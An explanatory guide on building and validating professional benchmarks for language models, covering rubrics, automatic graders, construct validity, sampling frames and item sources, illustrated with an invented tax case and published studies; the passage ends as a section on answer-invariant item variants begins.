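# How to design and judge benchmarks for language models in medicine, law, finance and mental health support

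## What a professional benchmark consists of

A professional benchmark is a set of tasks from a field such as medicine, law or finance, together with a way of grading a language model's responses. Language models are the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and a hospital or law firm choosing between models often starts with those scores.

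Benchmarks have the same parts in every field. An *item* is one question, case file or conversation that the model must respond to. Each item has either a *reference answer*, or answer key, which is the answer the builders accept as correct, or a *rubric*, which is a list of weighted criteria for judging an open-ended response. A *grader*, human or software, checks the response against the reference answer or rubric. The *score* combines the grader's verdicts on all the items.

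### One item from prompt to score

In the invented country of Arvenia, anyone who sells a home pays 20% tax on the gain, after deducting renovation costs. The law exempts part of the gain, in proportion to the years the owner lived in the home, but only if the owner files a notice with the tax office before the sale completes.

A client writes that she bought a flat for 200,000 crowns, lived in it for six years, rented it out for two, and has agreed to sell it for 300,000. The sale completes next month, and she asks whether she will owe tax and whether she should do anything. Her gain is 100,000 crowns. Because she lived in the flat for six of the eight years, 75,000 of the gain can be exempt, and she would owe 5,000 in tax on the remaining 25,000. She must give notice to get the exemption. Otherwise the whole gain is taxed at the same 20% rate, and she owes 20,000.

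The easiest way to turn this case into a benchmark item is to ask only for the amount of tax and store "5,000 crowns" as the reference answer. A few lines of code can grade the responses, and nobody will dispute the result. But the item then leaves out the notice, which the client most needs to hear about.

To keep her question whole, the builders need a rubric. Each *criterion* in it is one statement that a grader marks as met or not met, and each carries points, with negative points for faults. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had legal and financial experts set weights between −10 and 10. An Arvenian rubric on that scale might look like this, with the verdicts on three possible responses:

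| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the client to file the notice before the sale completes | +10 | not met | met | met |
| States that a quarter of the gain is taxable | +8 | met | met | not met |
| Gives the tax as 5,000 crowns | +5 | met | not met | not met |
| Mentions that renovation costs reduce the gain | +2 | met | not met | met |
| States that the whole gain is exempt | −9 | not met | not met | met |
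| Points earned, out of 25 | | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Item score | | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The item score is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive points, and the model's score is the mean of its item scores. A model that wrote response A and scored 0.80 and 0.25 on two other items would score 0.55 overall.

An expert could decide whether the response meets each criterion, but more often an *automatic grader* does. This is a second language model, also called an "LLM judge". For a set of Chinese medical cases, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the grader the case, the response and a single criterion, and the grader returns a yes or no with a short reason. It then starts afresh on the next criterion.

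Rubrics can also be coarser than the Arvenian one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, analytic rubrics, which give separate marks for qualities such as accuracy, and atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. The Arvenian rubric is atomic, so anyone who doubts the 0.60 can see on which line response A lost points.

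### Why professional work is hard to grade

Response A is accurate on every point it covers and scores 0.60, but it would cost the client 15,000 crowns because it never mentions the notice. That omission loses ten of the 25 points, which may be too small a penalty. Professional errors vary greatly in severity, and adding up points hides the difference unless the scoring is designed to reflect it. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on company filings, gives an automatic zero to any response that relies on the wrong filing or fiscal year, whatever else the response contains. Zheng and colleagues weighted all 30 criteria in each of their cases equally, and they acknowledge that equal weights do not capture how severe a clinical error is.

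Then there is the trouble that good answers differ. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, went back over 60,896 verdicts that physicians had given on responses in HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI. Each verdict concerned one criterion, usually with two physicians per case, and the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Some of this traces back to the items: where a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of a split more than doubled, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. (Even so, missing context accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.)

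Zheng and colleagues found the same problem when they asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the cases and had a separate group of physicians grade the answers. The answers met 34% of the criteria, about ten out of thirty. This doesn't show that the doctors were incompetent, since a busy doctor's sensible reply may omit much that a thorough colleague with time to write a rubric would list.

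The right answer also depends on where the client lives and who the patient is. Advice about the Arvenian notice would be useless in another jurisdiction. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) point out in *LegalBench* that even within the United States, the relevant rule might differ between California and New York. In medicine, Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians general criteria as a guide, including whether a response avoids drugs that China's medicines regulator has not approved and whether it prefers Chinese guidelines to foreign ones. A response that would do well in Boston could lose points on both. So an item has to state the facts that settle the answer, or the rubric has to reward a model for asking about them.

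All of this calls for experts, who are scarce and slow. A layperson can check whether "5,000" appears in a response but cannot tell whether a treatment plan is safe. Zheng and colleagues needed 141 physicians to build 2,500 cases. An easy case took about eight hours to write and a hard one sixteen, plus two to four hours for independent review, so the writing alone comes to roughly 30,000 hours. They put the cost of construction at around RMB 1.6 million, or less than RMB 60 per hour of writing, which looks low for hospital doctors and suggests that one of these figures is imprecise. Either way, few teams can afford to bring the same experts back to grade every new model, which is the main reason so much grading is automatic.

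### From exam questions to rubrics to agent tasks

The early benchmarks avoided most of these problems by borrowing questions that already had agreed answers. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built MedQA from medical licensing exams and practice tests. Its English part has 12,723 questions, each with four options and one right answer. A typical question gives a paragraph of history and laboratory results for a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. The model must pick the most likely cause, in this case *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The best method of 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right.

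By September 2026 the top score on MedQA had reached 94.7%, in tests of fourteen models reported in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026). Two models tied at that score, and the weakest scored 67.5%, above the human pass mark of 60%. The tests did not include the leading general models from Anthropic or Google. MedQA is close to *saturation*, the state in which leading models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation more strictly, requiring the top models to be statistically indistinguishable and also near the highest level anyone has observed, since models can have similar scores well below the ceiling.

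High scores on such questions may also be partly due to the answer options, which doctors don't have when they see patients. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop may have occurred because a question that ends "which of the following" makes less sense without them.

Law and finance had comparable benchmarks by 2023. LegalBench has 162 tasks, many of them written by legal professionals. Guha and colleagues sorted them by the type of reasoning they require, such as spotting the legal issue, recalling the rule or applying it to facts. They illustrate these steps by asking for the principal place of business of a company that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. Under the rule, it is the place where the senior officers direct the company, so the answer is California. For finance,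 *FINANCEBENCH*, by Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, contains 10,231 questions about companies' public filings, each with an answer and the passage that supports it. One asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022, which was $63,078 million. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of the time, failed on 81% of a sample of 150 questions when it had to search the filings for the evidence. Experts checked the answers from all the tested configurations by hand, 2,400 in total, so grading still took expert work even though the answers were short.

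Lawyers and clients rarely start with a clear legal question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that items like those in LegalBench reach the model after a lawyer has already turned a messy situation into one. The score may be a fair guide for a lawyer who uses a model on a client's behalf. Someone without a lawyer has to do that preparation alone, and nobody has established how the score relates to that case. In China, *LexRubric* (2026), which covers open-ended legal tasks, similarly reports that most strong models do better on judicial exam questions than on consultations, where users give longer and more varied accounts of their problems.

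Rubrics made it practical to grade that sort of open question in bulk, and from 2025 they spread quickly. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released that year. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. Language models, not real patients, produced most of the conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 marks it as met or not met. The score for a conversation is the points for the criteria met divided by the positive points available. These scores are averaged over conversations, and an average below zero is raised to zero (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *HealthBench-Psych*). GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, had a published score of 0.16, and GPT-4.1 had 0.48. OpenAI, Anthropic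 and Meta have since cited HealthBench in the documents that accompany their models.

A rubric gives credit for sound steps as well as for the right result. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) graded the same financial research tasks by rubric and by final answer, and every model scored higher on the rubric, by 16 points on average. As of June 2026, the best systems stayed below 60% on the rubric and below 45% on final answers. The two methods ranked 41 of 45 pairs of models in the same order. In one of the exceptions, a Gemini Pro model beat the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash by 8.7 points on final answers but trailed it by 2.3 on the rubric.

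In 2026 attention moved to *agents*, which are language models that work through a task in steps, opening files and running software. The item is now a request plus a folder of documents, and the response may be a spreadsheet or a contract. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces full of files. In January 2026 the best scores were 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting, and models have improved considerably since. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) lists similar benchmarks in which the outputs include financial models, legal documents and clinical notes.

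Partial credit is a poor fit for this kind of work because a client cannot use a contract that is only mostly complete. *DAYJOB* (2026), whose tasks produce documents such as insurance appeal letters and credit memos, therefore counts a task as done only when the response meets its full rubric. All three Arvenian responses fail under that rule. Other benchmarks don't use a rubric. According to *ShellBench* (2026), GDPval has experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, while AutomationBench runs fixed checks on the state of a set of simulated business applications after the agent has finished.

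### The order of work

Whatever form the items take, a team building a benchmark does best to make its decisions in order, because each one limits the next. The team first defines the *construct*, the ability or quality that the benchmark should measure, such as sound tax advice. It can then choose and write items that call for it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct rather than something else, such as skill at eliminating wrong options.

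The team next sets the reference answers. Where experts differ, it merges their ratings into a single verdict, the *consensus label*, by majority or by discussion. For open-ended items, it writes a rubric, decides how the points combine, and tests the result on actual responses before relying on it. It must then check the graders, usually by measuring *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same response, with or without a correction for chance agreement. The team needs this figure for pairs of experts as well as for experts against the automatic grader, because a grader that matches physicians 75% of the time may look poor even if physicians match each other about as often.

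Ranking models is worthwhile only at this point. A claim that a model equals professionals also needs a *human baseline*, which is the score of professionals who did the same tasks under stated conditions. A benchmark can become less useful after release because its items or answers may end up in a model's training data, which is called *contamination*. Builders guard against this by keeping some items private in a *held-out set*.

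Each of these steps is harder in mental health support, because people disagree about what a good response is and a bad one can do grave harm. Flathers and colleagues observe that existing tests in this field mostly cover detecting suicide risk and classifying diagnoses, which are poor stand-ins for the open-ended conversations people have. In any field, the last step is to decide what the score can justify, such as whether a 0.55 on Arvenian tax questions is a reason to let the model answer clients without a tax adviser reading its replies first.

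## Stating what the score is meant to show

Before a team collects any items, it should write down the claim it wants the score to support. That claim should cover who will use the model, for which task and under what conditions, and what decision the score will inform.

"Good at medicine" has none of this. Suppose a group of clinics wonders whether a model could help its nurses, who spend hours each day answering patients' messages about blood tests. A testable claim might read:

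> Nurses will use the model to draft replies to adult patients who send in a routine blood report and ask what it means. Given the full report and the patient's age and list of medicines, the model will state the right urgency (hospital today, appointment this week, or no action) in at least 95% of cases. It will miss at most one in 200 of the cases that need hospital today. If the model meets both limits, nurses may send its drafts after reading them. Otherwise, they will keep writing the replies themselves.

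Someone could now show the claim to be false. The claim also determines what the test must include: blood reports from adults, graders who judge urgency, and enough cases that need hospital care that day. The testers would need about 600 of these cases without a single miss to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below one in 200. A team that works this out early can find enough cases or relax the limit.

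Official guidance now recommends the same order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to settle their purpose, define the construct, and then consider whether the evaluation measures it, all before they run anything. The US standards agency, NIST, also puts objectives first in its draft guidance of January 2026, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network warns that deciding to grade automatically can push a team towards measuring whatever a machine scores easily. For the clinics, that might mean checking whether a reply mentions the abnormal value but never whether its advice was right.

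In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of measurement: a broad background concept, such as "good at medicine"; a systematized concept, which is an explicit account of what those words cover; the measuring instrument, here the items and rubric; and the individual measurements. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument, without defining what they want to measure.

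A written claim also makes clear what else must be true for it to hold. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws on the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. On this view, a high score on MedQA can be good evidence that a model knows what licensing exams cover but poor evidence about the nurses' drafts. The team states the inference it wants to draw, then lists the conditions under which it holds. The clinics' inference holds only if the test reports resemble the ones patients send, the graders recognise an emergency, and the nurses actually read each draft, all of which the clinics can check.

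### Kinds of validity and the evidence for them

Psychologists have long tested things they cannot observe directly, such as personality, and benchmark builders have borrowed their vocabulary. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats the kinds of validity below as features of a test that bear on its construct validity.

*Content validity* means that the items cover every important part of the construct. The Arvenian tax item lacked it because it asked only for an amount and left out the notice. Whole benchmarks can have the same fault. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, profiled 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks and found laboratory results in only 5.2% of them and raw clinical documents in 0.6%. A model could do well on those benchmarks and still be poor at the clinics' task. To collect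 evidence of content validity, the clinics would sort a few months of real messages by type, sort the items in the same way and compare the proportions. Doctors would then add rare cases that matter, such as a dangerous potassium level.

A test can cover the right topics but present them unrealistically. *Ecological validity* is the degree to which a test's tasks and conditions resemble the real work. A tenant might send a lawyer eleven emails and a photograph of a lease and ask, "Can he do this?", whereas a benchmark item would give one tidy paragraph and name the legal issue. To find out whether the difference matters, a team can convert a sample of its items to the form clients use and check whether the scores change.

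*Predictive validity* means that scores forecast how well models later do the work. A bank could score several models on a benchmark of credit memos, let its analysts use each model for three months, and count the errors that reviewers find. If the higher-scoring models don't make fewer errors, the benchmark is a bad guide to which model to buy. Few teams collect this evidence because it is slow and expensive to gather. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) used a quicker method. They checked popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and found significant gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the wider term *criterion validity* for any comparison with an outside measure, taken either later or at the same time.

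The last two kinds depend on comparisons with other tests. A benchmark of contract review has *convergent validity* if it ranks models in much the same order as another benchmark of contract review. It has *discriminant validity* if its ranking agrees more closely with that benchmark's than with the ranking from a test of something else, such as medical knowledge. A table of correlations between rankings provides the evidence for both.

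Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) built such a table in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, dropped those with saturated scores or formatting problems, and compared model rankings on the remaining 48. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with one another, so a builder who advertises a test of legal reasoning should show that it is not mostly a test of legal knowledge. The rankings did distinguish some concepts, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Models that were better at the first tended to be worse at the second, so a single "caution" score would hide a trade-off that matters to anyone offering legal or medical advice.

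In the same analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks graded by a language model with all the others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. Many professional benchmarks now use automatic graders, so two of them may agree for reasons unrelated to law or medicine. Agreement with a test that experts marked by hand would be more convincing.

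Larger models do better at almost everything, so benchmark scores correlate even when the benchmarks measure different things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the "capabilities" that standard statistical methods extract from scores are often proxies for model size. Desai and colleagues did not remove such a general factor, which may partly explain why reasoning and knowledge looked alike. A team with enough models can reduce this effect by comparing those of similar size.

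### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often builders do any of this. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and coded each for what it measured, how, and what its authors claimed. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

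Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the construct, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, though merely suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better was enough to count. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

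The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, as well as those in specialist journals, so professional benchmarks may do better or worse than these figures. Its eight recommendations apply to them all the same:

1. Define the construct precisely, state what it excludes, and score its parts separately.
2. Measure only the construct. If items demand a strict output format, check whether models are failing on the format.
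3. Sample items so that they represent the whole range of tasks, and don't just take what is at hand.
4. Report the weaknesses of any exam or older benchmark you reuse. Questions from an exam that bans calculators, for example, have conveniently easy numbers.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by holding some items back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of scores, and compare models statistically.
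7. Study the models' errors to see whether they come from the construct or from something else.
8. Justify each step from the construct to the tasks, the scoring and the final claim.

Bean and colleagues tried the list on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judged the benchmark generally valid for measuring skill at such problems, but wanted more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". NIST similarly criticises claims of mathematical reasoning that rest on accuracy at answering maths problems.

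Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, present MedCheck, a longer checklist specific to medicine. Its 46 questions cover five stages: design, data, running the tests, validation, and documentation and upkeep. They applied it to 56 medical benchmarks. A language model proposed scores from each benchmark's paper and documentation, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them. Each criterion scored 0 if not met, 1 if partly met and 2 if fully met.

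Almost all the benchmarks (98%) stated their objectives, but 45% left safety and fairness out of the design, 55% had no clear data audit or expert review, and 88% did nothing about contamination. In running the tests, 89% did not check whether models were robust to small changes in the input, and 91% did not examine how models handle uncertainty. Only 54% made a convincing case for their content validity, and 38% used highly realistic scenarios.

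MedCheck works better as a list of questions than as a total score. Each of its 46 questions is worth up to two points, so a benchmark can get as many points for having a public feedback channel as for showing that its scores track real clinical performance. Only one question covers that evidence. Seeing a model's scores first may also have swayed the researchers. Whether a missing feature is a fault depends on what the benchmark claims to test, since one that claims only to test medical knowledge doesn't need realistic scenarios.

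### One construct at three levels

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese benchmark, to measure evidence-based clinical reasoning. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, they define this as identifying the evidence relevant to a patient, establishing how it applies, and being no more certain than the evidence allows. Fourteen clinicians helped build the benchmark, and every criterion that makes a medical claim links to the passage that supports it.

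The benchmark tests the construct at three levels. The score is the share of rubric points earned, except that a response with any safety-critical error scores zero for that item.

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question on one guideline recommendation | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standardised cases | 852 | An explicit clinical question with the facts needed to answer it | 0.292 to 0.658 |
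| Cases from real records | 365 | A complete laboratory report and limited background, with the clinical problem unstated | 0.182 to 0.447 |

Ideally, each fall in score would point to a different failure. One of the real-record cases concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. One model might recite the rule for judging that risk but misapply it to a patient whose details it has been given. Another might handle that patient correctly when asked about scarring, yet overlook the problem in a page of blood results. The second model lacks what Zhao and colleagues call "evidence activation", the ability to recognise an unstated problem, without which it cannot apply any evidence. The difference matters to the clinics because a nurse who knows what to ask could make up for a failure of activation, but a patient who only sends in a report could not.

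Zhao and colleagues warn that the actual falls can't be read so neatly. The format changes from multiple choice to free text between the first two levels, and the levels also cover different clinical content and use different mixes of criteria. On the real records, some criteria rewarded stating the relevant rule and naming a source for it, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A response could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points. Models averaged 0.165 on the criteria for rules and sources and 0.366 on applying the evidence. Zhao and colleagues defend the criteria by arguing that a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is a fair reason to reward sources, but the prompt should then ask for them.

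A cleaner design would use the same cases at all three levels. The model would first state the rule, then apply it to a patient whose relevant values it has been given, and finally receive that patient's full report with no question attached. If the graders used the same criteria wherever the levels overlapped, a drop in score from one level to the next would be much easier to explain. Doctors would have to take the test too, because without their scores nobody knows whether 0.447 is poor, and the physicians in ClinConsensus also scored low.

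Even with these flaws, separate scores for each level are more useful than one total. On guideline knowledge, at most seven questions separated the ten models. The rankings on the other two levels had a correlation of only 0.19, although ten models are too few to estimate this precisely. OpenEvidence, a system made for medicine, came seventh on the standardised cases and first on the real records. Zhao and colleagues used it through its website, unlike the other models, so the comparison is not quite even. If the clinics had chosen a system by its score on the standardised cases, they would have passed over the one that did best on laboratory reports, which are what their patients send.

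## Choosing and writing the tasks

The clinics' claim was about a single task, but most professional benchmarks are meant to support a claim about a whole job, such as advising on tax, that involves dozens of tasks. A team needs a *sampling frame* to decide which tasks to include and how many items to write for each. This is a list of the field's tasks, with how often each one comes up and how much harm it does when done badly. Teams without one tend to write items about cases they happen to remember or can mark easily.

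### Drawing up a sampling frame

Suppose a firm of tax advisers wants a benchmark of 100 items that covers its clients' requests. It counts last year's requests of each type. Its senior advisers then review old complaints and penalties, and rate the harm of a bad answer to each type of request from 1 (a nuisance, easily put right) to 5 (a large and permanent loss). The firm multiplies each type's frequency by its harm rating and divides the 100 items among the types in proportion to the results.

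| Task | Share of requests | Harm | Share × harm | Items in proportion | Items with a minimum of 10 | Items one model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's annual return | 50% | 1 | 50 | 25 | 19 | 18 |
| Small-business return | 20% | 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Reply to a tax office letter | 14% | 3 | 42 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Sale of a home | 10% | 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Inheritance | 4% | 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
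| Move abroad | 2% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 100% | | 200 | 100 | 100 | 66 |

Strictly proportional allocation would give moves abroad four items, too few to show much about a model. The firm therefore sets a minimum of ten and gives employees' returns six fewer.

The model passes 66 of the 100 items, but it would handle more than 66% of real requests well, because risky tasks make up a larger share of the test than of the requests clients send. Weighting each row's pass rate by its share of requests gives 81%. A manager planning staff numbers would want the 81%, while the firm's insurer would care more that the model fails half of the home sales, so reporting results by row serves both.

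The harm ratings are the weakest part of the frame. A botched inheritance may cost a client a thousand times as much as a botched return, rather than five times, and two sensible advisers could rate the harm differently. The firm should publish its ratings and check whether using another scale changes which model scores highest.

Each row then needs to be divided into cells. For example, the 20 home sales could be split by whether the owner ever rented out the home and whether the client has given all the facts, making four cells of five items each. Listing the cells makes it easy to see which are still empty. *TaxLab*, a US personal tax benchmark from DAPLab at Columbia University, is structured around the fields of the tax forms, because it is otherwise hard to tell what range of situations a tax benchmark covers. This works well for filing returns but less well for tax advice, which doesn't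 follow a form.

### What convenience leaves out

Some benchmark builders start from a list of the work people do. To build GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in them with largely digital work, and had experts write 30 tasks for each (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Giving every occupation the same number of tasks ignores how many people do each job, but it ensures that all 44 are covered.

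*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, using a language model to match their tasks to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and what people do in them. GDPval's 220 public tasks touched 48% of the broad domains of work, while WebShop's 12,251 online shopping tasks touched 9%. Across all 43 benchmarks, programming dominated. Legal work accounted for 0.3% of the examples and management for 1.4%, although most of the work in both is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience", meaning that builders favour fields where they can state a task briefly and verify the result easily.

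Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 more recent benchmarks and counts an O*NET task as covered if at least five benchmark prompts match it. By that rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Six of the 22 job families have no covered tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks well but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though AI could affect their work about as much as lawyers' work.

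For these totals, Mercor counted only benchmarks that ask a model to carry out work, not sets of questions and answers, which may be one reason why only 12 of 89 occupations in the healthcare practitioner family are covered. Many O*NET tasks are also physical, so no benchmark of documents could include them. The count is generous in another respect, because an occupation counts as covered if just one of its tasks is. Five of the seven legal occupations count as covered under this rule, but a lawyer's 22 listed tasks include presenting evidence in court and supervising assistants. Mercor calls the results provisional and says that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is.

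Mercor also has a commercial interest in the subject because it supplies experts to AI companies, runs its own APEX benchmarks and serves businesses that deploy AI. It could develop a product to fill a gap on the map. Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, found a similar pattern, so the broad finding is easier to trust than the exact percentages.

### Where items come from

With the frame in hand, the team has to fill the cells, and it has four main sources.

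| Source | Realism | Privacy risk | Cost | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | Low | None | Low | Gives exactly the facts needed, and models may have trained on the questions |
| Real records and past work | High | High | Moderate, for permission, anonymising and checking | Records what someone did, which may not have been right |
| Experts' own cases | Medium to high | Low if the expert changes enough details | High | The author knows the answer and leaves out the distractions |
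| Text written by models | Low to medium | Low | Very low, apart from checking | Simple cases that resemble one another |

Samples of real work can be inexpensive to buy. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, paid freelancers an average of $41 for an old work sample, according to Brand and Burnham. The original clients had paid about $600 per project, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. But the benchmark includes only projects whose results a grader could judge by looking or listening, so it is mostly design, video and similar work. Brand and Burnham also point out that removing personal and proprietary details can simplify the data, and that they cannot tell what nuance is missing when the people who supply tasks have little incentive to make them realistic.

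Health records bring the greatest privacy problems, and a benchmark based on them may also include other material. *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,996 questions, mostly in Chinese, drawn from electronic health records and expert-designed scenarios. Medical professionals wrote a reference answer and a checklist for each question. One item sets a recognisable doctor's task, writing a medical record for a patient who may have a deep vein clot and has a history of a clotting disorder. Another is a chemistry question about the electron density of a hydroxyl group. Zhang and colleagues state that the questions do not come from public internet sources, but their appendix lists public datasets among the material, including a collection of Chinese medical exams. Some of this material may have been in a model's training data.

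Ten physicians then checked a sample, each in their own specialty, and judged 86% of the items factually correct. They may have been strict, since they passed only 70% of a sample from MedQA. Still, an error rate close to 14% would matter when the best of 13 models scored 64%. A team that mixes sources should label every item with its source so that users can see the scores on real records separately.

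Using text written by models is the cheapest way to fill a cell, but it also makes near-copies most likely. Wang and colleagues found that many automatically generated benchmarks contained only simplified fragments of real work, while tasks written by people more often combined several fields and skills. They advise anyone generating tasks to start from realistic combinations of fields and skills rather than abstract templates. For the Arvenian firm, this would mean giving the model one cell at a time, with the facts of a real but disguised case, and having an adviser reject anything no client would write.

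### Why tidy prompts miss professional judgment

Experts and exam boards tend to write questions that include all the facts needed to answer them. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gives the model all the information required for a US personal tax return and asks it to calculate the result. The best models of July 2025 got less than a third of the returns right, so the test was hard enough. But, as in LegalBench, someone had already worked out which facts mattered.

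In October 2026 the company Surge AI added a tax edition to *DAYJOB*. It has 50 assignments, each with a client's request and a folder of records. They contain 1,789 files in total, with a median of 30 per assignment and a maximum of 123. Tax experts based the assignments on situations from their own work, and each went through three layers of expert review. In one assignment, the client services silos and assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a log shows its crews working in five states, where it may owe tax. Another includes a photograph of a handwritten receipt that the agent must reconcile with the spending records.

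Anna's case needs hardly any paperwork. She moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US law lets a seller exclude up to $250,000 of gain if she lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna lived there for more than two and a half of the five years before January 2027, so either date is fine. She didn't ask about a later sale, but sales can be delayed. If hers happens after the end of August 2027, she will have lived there for less than two of the previous five years and could lose the exclusion.

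OpenAI's model Astra compared the two dates correctly but left out the August deadline in all five of its attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five. If the prompt had asked "By when must Anna sell?", the item would have tested only whether a model can count back five years. Opus failed elsewhere in the same benchmark when it told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, which nobody had verified, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that claim.

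The highest pass rate on DAYJOB: Tax was 10.8%, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Vals AI's *TaxEval*, a set of tax questions, the top score had reached 80.4% by September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on it because it is saturated. Most of this gap could come from the strict scoring rule in DAYJOB: Tax rather than its messy folders. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so on a task with 20 criteria it can miss at most one. A model that meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 7% of such tasks.

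Surge AI, like Mercor, sells to the companies whose models it tests. Its website offers data, training services and experts, and it has reported on training it did on an NVIDIA model. A low score on its benchmark suggests that AI companies need more of what it sells. That doesn't make the score wrong. Surge AI has released the dataset, so outsiders can inspect the tasks and decide whether the criteria are fair.

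A benchmark can also be messy in ways that have little to do with judgment. Brand and Burnham report that the folders in APEX-Agents contain duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients, and say they cannot tell how realistic this constructed mess is. Mercor (2026) reported that many agents failed on those tasks because they couldn't manage ambiguity or find the right file. Finding a file is part of the work, but a client who cares about legal reasoning would want to know whether an agent failed because of the ambiguity or because it couldn't find the file.

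One way to test separately whether a model can find facts and whether it notices missing ones is to write the complete case first, then hide or remove one decisive fact. In the Arvenian home sale, that could be the number of years the client lived in the flat. The first version states the number in the request, the second includes it only in an old electricity contract in the folder, and the third omits it, so the model has to ask. If a model does well on the first version and badly on the second, it has trouble finding facts. If it fails only on the third, it doesn't notice what is missing.

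The third version needs someone to answer the question. *TaxLab* provides a simulated taxpayer, whom the agent must question about missing information, much as some mental health benchmarks use simulated patients. In Brand and Burnham's three benchmarks, the model has no one to question; it gets one fixed prompt and returns one set of files. Drafting a legal agreement also involves finding out what the client has not said. For *LawFlow* (2025), a dataset of legal work, researchers recorded law students thinking aloud as they worked through forming a business from start to finish. A benchmark team can use recordings like these to find the points in the work where decisions are made.

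### Variants that should leave the answer unchanged

Clients with the same problem describe it differently. A team can test whether a model's answer depends on the wording by writing several variants of an item that differ only in ways that shouldn't change the answer.

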